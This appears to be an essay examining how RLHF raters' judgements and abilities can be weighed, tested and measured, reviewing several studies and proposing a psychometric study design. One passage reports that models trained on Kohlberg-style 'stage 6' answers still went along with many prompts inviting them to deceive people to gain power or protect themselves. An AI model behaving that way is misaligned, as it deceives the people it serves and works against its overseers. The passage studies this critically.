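**Evidence.** Raters help the designers find out something they don't already know. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. Raters' capacity matters greatly here, and adding raters can't replace it. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous dose. A majority of five raters will recognise it 68% of the time, and a majority of 15 will recognise it 79% of the time. If each rater's chance is only 40%, the figures are 32% and 21%, so adding raters makes the result worse.

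Raters can also give evidence about a community's views, such as whether its members would find a reply offensive. For this purpose, a representative sample is usually more useful than a panel of experts, although some people may be unusually good at knowing what others think.

**Authority.** Raters help decide what the model should do, as a "mini-legislature" for the wider public. Their decision carries weight because they represent that public, whether or not the decision is correct. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the policy on answering needs democratic input. Giving extra votes to people who know more about politics would undermine the reason for consulting a representative group. Raters still have to understand the options, but developers can explain them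 to everyone.

The roles call for different procedures.

| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement between raters a good sign? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Yes, according to Coyne | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Keep the percentages |
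| Authority | A random, representative group | No | Depends on what would be fair |

Developers create problems when they give a panel incompatible roles. If a company recruits a representative panel and then dismisses members who disagree with its staff, the panel has no independent authority. Coyne warns that a company could also present such a panel as independent to appear less responsible for its model's behaviour.

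Vague instructions cause a less obvious version of this problem. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean following company policy, community standards or their own judgement. The resulting labels would mix answers to different questions.

### Does this settle the dispute?

Coyne's distinction resolves much of the conflict between perspectivists and people who would weight raters by skill. A rater's medical knowledge should give their judgment more weight on a drug dose, but not on a model's policy for political questions. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) take a similar position, describing a range of labelling methods from "democratic" to "expert-driven" and asking researchers to choose openly among them.

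But an ordinary preference label can combine all three roles. When Amina chooses the warm reply with the bad advice about wine, her label covers the company's style, a fact about sleep and perhaps a view about what chatbots should tell mourners. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on each. The developer must then decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for comfort. Coyne acknowledges this and says that the choice of weights is itself a question for extension, evidence or authority. That answer is consistent, but people can still dispute the weights.

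People can also disagree about which role applies. Someone who thinks a model should always state established facts will see no reason to put the election question to a vote.

Using labels as evidence has another problem. Coyne considers agreement between raters a suitable check on factual judgements, but a developer who relied on it would still give Elsa less weight than the people who share a mistake.

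The two sides can come close to agreeing on hate speech. Fleisig and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, so a rater who recognises a coded insult that others miss should have more influence. This is weighting by skill, and perspectivists have good reason to support it as long as skill isn't measured by agreement with the majority. A developer could test raters on coded phrases with documented meanings and give more weight to those who recognise them, whatever group they belong to.

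## Direct tests of rater capacity

Elsa, a rater, rejects the reply that recommends wine before bed, and sleep research supports her choice. This is weak evidence of her ability, because a rater who dislikes warm replies would also have rejected it. A claim that a rater has a capacity should pass four tests.

- **It lasts.** A month later, Elsa still catches mistakes of this kind.
- **It carries over to new items.** She also catches mistakes she hasn't seen before, such as a wrong claim about sleeping pills.
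- **It survives changes of state.** She may catch fewer mistakes when she is tired, but she still catches more than equally tired colleagues do.
- **It predicts performance against an external criterion.** Her choices match what sleep research has found.

A preference for short replies could produce a pass on the first three tests, and luck could produce a pass on the fourth. Few researchers have tried to measure raters' abilities, as opposed to traits such as politics or education. In PluriHarms, those traits did not predict even which raters would be inconsistent.

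### Rationality scores

*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct attempt to test rater capacity. Ten people with university degrees took a 20-item reasoning test, and the researchers grouped them by score. The participants then judged whether GPT-4 had correctly answered 25 multiple-choice questions about rationality. They also evaluated 25 questions that GPT-4 had written.

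The researchers compared two rounds of judgements on the same material. The high scorers repeated 92% of their judgements in the second round, and the low scorers repeated 45%. The high scorers disagreed with the expert labels 8% of the time, and the low scorers 34%.

These are large differences, but the low scorers' 66% accuracy is hard to reconcile with their 45% consistency. Someone who is right 66% of the time should repeat at least 55% of their yes-or-no judgements (0.66² + 0.34²), even if they have forgotten the first round, and tossing a coin would repeat 50% on average. Something may have changed between the rounds, but the paper doesn't report how far apart they were. It also doesn't give the size of each group, and its results section calls the groups "legal experts" and the "general population", which the description of the method doesn't mention.

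The high scorers could also have got their results by approving every answer. The paper does not report how many of GPT-4's answers were wrong. If only two of the 25 were, a rater who approved everything would be perfectly consistent and disagree with the expert labels 8% of the time.

An expert's label works as an external criterion when something besides the expert's opinion could show that it is wrong. Clinical trials could contradict a doctor's verdict on a dose, but a counsellor's verdict on how much sympathy to offer can be checked only if someone finds out what happened to the people who received it. One psychology PhD student wrote all the labels here, which would be a serious weakness if the task were to judge warmth. It matters less for reasoning problems because other people can check the answers.

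The test used to sort the raters was also very similar to the task they then performed. People who are good at reasoning problems can probably mark other people's answers to them, but they may not be able to judge a reply to someone who is grieving. Alsagheer and colleagues still recommend screening raters by competence and giving more weight to reliable ones. That is sensible for questions like the ones they used, though ten people are too few to set a pass mark.

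### Scepticism on checkable items

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample and a better criterion. Its 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly found in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and they knew the right figures from an earlier project in which experts had labelled the tables in two stages. Each worker saw ten tables. The researchers used the first three to create a good or bad first impression of the AI and scored the other seven, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

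A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The sceptics were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes predicted accuracy better than demographics did.

An attitude can look like a skill if the test rewards it. Suppose two workers know the same amount about emissions, but one rejects 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong suggestions. That worker's accuracy is 1.4 points higher when four of the seven suggestions are wrong, but would be 7.1 points lower if only one were. Scepticism could therefore become a handicap once the AI improved. Sceptics may also have read the tables more closely, which would be a real advantage. A researcher could check this by comparing how much more often each worker rejects wrong suggestions than right ones.

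The study has clearer evidence about knowledge. Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules to spot. At that rate, a majority vote of five independent workers would catch the error only 18% of the time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either. This may be because the bonus was only 75 pence, but the researchers also suggest that workers were already doing their best.

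Some of the 31% who caught the error may not have understood the rules, since anyone who rejected every suggestion would also have caught it. In another table, from BlackBerry, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to people who did not know two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted it. A worker who knows the rules gets both tables right, while one who accepts or rejects every suggestion gets only one right. Pairs of items like these are a good way to separate knowledge from a general tendency to accept or reject.

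### Lay and clinically trained raters

Emotional support is a harder case, and closer to the reply to the grieving user. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once without a persona, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies: *soothing*, which comforts the user; *reframing*, which offers another way to see the situation; and *endorsing*, which agrees with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. Compared with the no-persona replies, the friend's endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist's endorsed less and reframed more.

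Ninety-four American crowd workers rated 90 of these replies. They found the friend and therapist personas about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so ordinary preference labels from them would have given a developer little reason to choose one over the other.

Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the same replies as the lay raters. Both marked the same 30 instances of endorsing, and a majority of the lay raters found 18 of those (60%). Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but their other figures suggest that much of the gap may come from the two groups using different thresholds for what counts as endorsing.

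| Behaviour | Found by lay majority when present | Marked by lay majority when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

By this simple measure, lay majorities could tell whether a behaviour was present about equally well for all three. They were more reluctant to call something endorsing, but clearer instructions or a few examples might change that. Individual lay raters, however, were much less reliable on endorsing than on the other two behaviours. Their intraclass correlation for endorsing was only 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means the ratings have nothing in common.

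The trained raters' judgments, which serve as the criterion, are also least reliable for endorsing. The two trained raters had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. For endorsing, the average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating about as well as the trained raters agreed with each other (0.41). This makes it hard to say how much better the trained raters were, but it doesn't show that a single layperson rates as well as a counsellor, because averages are less noisy than single ratings.

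Practice could explain part of any advantage the trained raters had. Each trained rater coded 60 replies, while each lay rater saw three and used simplified instructions. Chi and colleagues also point out that agreeing with a user who has been treated unfairly can be the right thing to do, so a rater who spots endorsement does not necessarily know which reply is better. They did not measure how the replies affected the people who wrote the posts, so the study tests only one component of good judgement.

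### Is a recognisable style an ability?

Labels with explanations provide more evidence about raters than labels alone. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each judgment. The researchers trained software to recognise the raters from their answers to 250 items and tested it on 250 others.

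The software picked the right rater 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Averaging helps because a single explanation is mostly about the sentences being labeled, and averaging over many items cancels out their subject matter but not the writer's habits. A second dataset, on whether two texts mean the same thing, gave similar results.

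Some of the habits are easy to describe. One rater wrote the longest explanations, while another used the most words like "might" and "could" and chose the neutral label most often. But the raters remained almost perfectly recognisable after the researchers removed everything that such surface features could predict, so the pattern probably includes how each person understood the task.

Some of these patterns sound like skills, such as checking the evidence or noticing what a sentence doesn't specify. In one item, the first sentence was "He's a bad lot" and the second said he was dishonest. A rater objected that bad people can be either honest or dishonest. A careful reader might well make this point, but so might someone who calls nearly everything neutral. Only a correct answer would distinguish these two raters, but Chen and colleagues deliberately treat all four raters' answers as valid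 alternatives.

A style that carries over to new items therefore counts only as a disposition until someone shows that it correlates with accuracy. The researchers did not compare explanations from different days, so the style may not even be lasting. If a rater wrote 50 explanations during one bad week, averaging them would preserve the effects of that week.

The distinction matters in practice because Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each rater. On the first dataset, their best method for reproducing a rater's style matched that rater's own label about 63% of the time. A developer could use such a model to get more labels like Elsa's, but it would copy her misconceptions along with her knowledge.

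### Ranking feedback by moral development

*Vertical Moral Growth* (2025) proposes ranking human feedback by the moral development of the people who give it, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At stage 1 people want to avoid punishment, at stage 3 they seek approval, at stage 4 they defer to laws, and at stage 6 they follow universal principles such as justice and human dignity. A longer version, *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (Endo, 2026), argues that averaging everyone's preferences dilutes principled judgements, and that developers should use only feedback from the highest stage.

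This claim is about rater capacity, but Endo's experiments had no human raters, so they did not measure any rater's stage or compare labels from people at different stages. GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas, answered them, and then rewrote its answers to fit stage 6. Experts checked the rewrites. Endo then trained several models on the rewrites and trained them to prefer the rewrites to the original answers.

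The results are still a reason for caution about selecting raters this way. After training, all the models scored higher on Kohlberg's scale when they discussed new dilemmas. Endo also gave them 40 prompts that invited them to deceive people to gain power or protect themselves. GPT-4o, tested in Japanese, went along with 5 of these prompts after training, down from 25. Two Llama models still went along with 30 and 35. The smallest Qwen model reached an average stage of 5.8 but went along with 20, slightly more than before training. Endo suggests that the lighter training method used for Llama and Qwen explains the difference. Whatever the cause, the models could learn to talk like stage 6 without acting like it, and a job applicant could presumably do the same.

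Kohlberg's scale is controversial. EBSCO's *Moral Development* explains that it makes reason and justice the main components of morality. In her book *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg built his stages from interviews with boys and ranked reasoning about rights and principles above reasoning about care and relationships. Her objection doesn't depend on whether women score lower on average. Suppose one rater chooses a reply by asking what this woman needs on the night she writes, and another by asking what honesty requires towards anyone. The second rater would tend to score higher on Kohlberg's scale, even if the first chose the reply that helped the woman more.

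Endo acknowledges Gilligan's criticism and calls stage 6 a starting point. A more serious problem for rater selection is that a stage describes the form of someone's reasoning. So before using stages to weight labels, a developer would need evidence that people at higher stages choose better replies by some other standard.

### What the experiments leave open

| Study | Lasts | Carries over to new items | Survives changes of state | External criterion |
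|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsagheer and colleagues | Two rounds, but no interval given | Yes, to very similar questions | Not tested | Yes, though one person wrote the labels |
| Beck and colleagues | Attitudes predicted accuracy a week later, but accuracy came from one session | Only within one task | Not tested | Yes |
| Chi and colleagues | Not tested | Only within one task | Not tested | Only the agreement of two trained raters |
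| Chen and colleagues | Not tested separately | Yes | Not tested | None |
| Endo | No human raters | No human raters | No human raters | No human raters |

The fourth column has the fewest entries, although audits of rater state and models of disagreement both need the information that belongs there. Psychologists have had the tools to collect it for decades.

### Latent state–trait theory

Someone who fills in a questionnaire about anxiety just before an exam will look more anxious than usual. *Latent state–trait theory* deals with this by splitting each score into three parts:

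score = trait + state residual + error

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* formally defines the *latent state* as the score expected from a person in a particular situation, and the *latent trait* as the score expected from that person across situations. The state residual is the difference between the two, and the error is the difference between the observed score and the latent state. In the current version of the theory, a trait belongs to a person at a particular time, so it can change as a rater gains experience.

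*Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* explains two ratios that summarise the results. *Consistency* is the share of score variance that comes from traits, and *occasion specificity* is the share that comes from state residuals. Their sum is the reliability of the score on that occasion.

Researchers can estimate both by splitting each session's test into halves. Mood and fatigue affect both halves of one session, but only lasting differences between people should link halves from different sessions. Suppose 60 questions have correct answers, and each half-test of 30 gives every rater a percentage score. The scores have a variance of 121 between raters. The covariance between two halves is 74 in the same session and 49 in different sessions. Then

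- trait variance = 49, so consistency = 49/121, or 0.40
- state variance = 74 − 49 = 25, so occasion specificity = 25/121, or 0.21
- error variance = 121 − 74 = 47

Raters' lasting accuracy has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the spread Mortágua assumed for simulated annotators. Their condition on the day adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points.

*Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* used this method because its sample was too small for a full statistical model. It cites evidence that the estimates are nearly unbiased with as few as ten people. Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise, so ten raters would be too few to draw conclusions about individual raters.

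The theory separates lasting differences from passing ones, but it can't separate ability from taste. A trait estimated from harm ratings will include the rater's severity, while one estimated from percentages of correct answers is lasting accuracy, which is much closer to a capacity.

Lasting accuracy could still come from a trick that works on only one kind of question. For example, a rater who spots bad health advice by looking for missing references would do well on that kind of item and no better than others elsewhere. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* addressed this by giving people 24 tasks twice and adding a fourth component for task-specific variance.

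### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* concerns how well a score from one set of conditions represents the scores a person would have received under others. Most researchers date it to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam, but Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that those four did most of the underlying research in the 1960s. In a 1965 paper, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser defined a person's *universe score* as the average over all possible observations. Nobody can make all of them, so researchers use the theory to estimate how far the observed score is likely to be from that average.

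Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the investigator decides which observations belong to the universe and that the theory doesn't prescribe an answer. If a developer includes only questions about sleep, a high score means that a rater is good at questions about sleep. Including tax questions and late shifts makes the claim broader and harder to support.

The usual procedure has two steps, which Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains in a tutorial on language models as raters. A *G-study* estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a *D-study* uses those estimates to plan a better measurement. The tutorial measures the quality of texts, but the same method can measure raters. If raters answer new questions in each session, the reliability of their average accuracy is

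generalizability = R / (R + S/s + E/n)

Here R is the variance of lasting accuracy between raters, S is the variance from each rater's condition in a session, E is the remaining variance for a single answer, s is the number of sessions and n is the total number of questions. The figures from the previous example, converted from percentages to proportions, are R = 0.0049, S = 0.0025 and E = 0.14. Generalizability is 0.61 with 240 questions in one session and 0.80 with the same questions spread over four sessions. Adding questions on the same day could not raise it above 0.66, because the rater would answer them all in the same mood and after the same night's sleep.

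Kishore's simulated data have a similar problem. Repeated scores from the same model with the same prompt had a median reliability of 0.93, but this fell to 0.74 when Kishore counted other models and prompts as acceptable too. The simulated models also favoured long answers. Neither their reliability nor their agreement with human raters revealed this bias, and Kishore found it only by testing for an effect of length.

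### A feasible study

Sixty raters would be enough for a useful first study. Each would do four sessions at least a week apart, two of them after a day off and two after three hours of ordinary labelling, in random order. A session would have 90 pairs of replies:

- 60 new pairs in which one reply is demonstrably better, half of them about health and half about tax
- 15 pairs that also appear in another session
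- 15 pairs with no agreed answer, such as two sound replies to a mourner that differ only in warmth

At a minute per pair, this comes to 360 hours of rating. The labelling before the tired sessions is work the developer needs anyway.

The answers to the checkable pairs should come from medical evidence and tax law, not from other raters' votes. Raters' tastes should not raise their scores either, so the warmer reply should be the better one in half of the pairs, and so should the longer one. Otherwise a rater who prefers plain replies could score well without knowing the answers, as raters sceptical of AI may have done with the emissions tables.

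Before each session, raters would report their sleep, tiredness and mood, and take a short reaction-time test. Bader, Columbus and colleagues complain in *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures* that researchers often improvise such measures, so a pilot should check that they detect the difference between a day off and three hours of work. Assigning the conditions matters even more than measuring them. According to *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, when researchers neither know nor control the situation, the state residual mixes the effects of situations with people's different reactions to them. Random assignment would show how three hours of work affects the average rater and how much raters differ in their response.

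Raters would also take a test of health and tax knowledge before the first session. If their scores predicted their accuracy, developers could use the test to find accurate raters without repeating the whole study.

With the variances from the earlier example, raters' average accuracy in the two rested sessions should correlate at about 0.67 with their average in the two tired ones. If passing states caused all the differences between raters, the correlation would be near zero. With sixty raters, the margin of error around 0.67 is about 0.14, which is small enough to distinguish these results easily.

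| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same raters do best on new pairs in every session, rested or tired | A lasting capacity |
| Everyone does worse when tired, but the same raters stay ahead | A lasting capacity, plus an effect of state on everyone |
| A rater's scores on two halves of a session are similar, but scores from different sessions are not | Rater state |
| Raters repeat their choices, but do well only when the warmer reply is the better one | Taste |
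| Raters who do well on health do no better than others on tax | Knowledge of a subject, not general skill at judging |
| Raters repeat the same wrong answers on health | A false belief |
| Raters hardly differ in accuracy | Everyone has the capacity or nobody does, depending on the average score |

The last row matters for companies that already screen their raters. All of these methods detect differences between people, so a group of equally good doctors would show almost no trait variance in medical accuracy. Adding some unscreened raters would give the methods differences to detect.

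### When no criterion is agreed

The 15 open pairs in each session have no correct answers, but they can show whether raters who do well on the checkable pairs share any preferences on the open ones. If the most accurate raters consistently preferred less warmth, their accuracy would not be a good reason for a developer to adopt that preference, because knowing about medicine and tax gives them no special authority on how to comfort people.

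Many open questions have parts that can be checked, such as whether a reply to the mourner gives safe advice about sleep or overlooks a hint that she is thinking of suicide. Developers can test raters on those parts and give weight to the ones who do well. Some other parts could be checked later against what happens to users. With users' consent, a company could randomly assign them to different kinds of reply, ask a week afterwards whether they had slept better or talked to a friend, and compare the answers. Such outcomes are noisy, but they don't depend on what raters or experts find appealing.

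Making raters' assumptions visible helps with what remains. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that presents the possible answers to an open question as a series of choices about framing, assumptions and values. In one part of the study, people ranked or rated four answers to a controversial or risky request, wrote instructions for how an AI should handle it, and revised those instructions after working through the choices behind the answers. The study's 15 participants, who were divided between this task, philosophy and poetry, said the system helped them see the decisions that led to an answer. Those decisions give a developer something more specific to examine than a vote, although seeing them doesn't in itself make the participants' revised instructions better.

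Amina, one of the five raters who disagreed about the wine, might still choose the warm reply after learning what alcohol does to sleep, and explain that comfort mattered more that night. More tests of her knowledge would not resolve the disagreement. The developer would have to decide whether the model should reflect her priorities.
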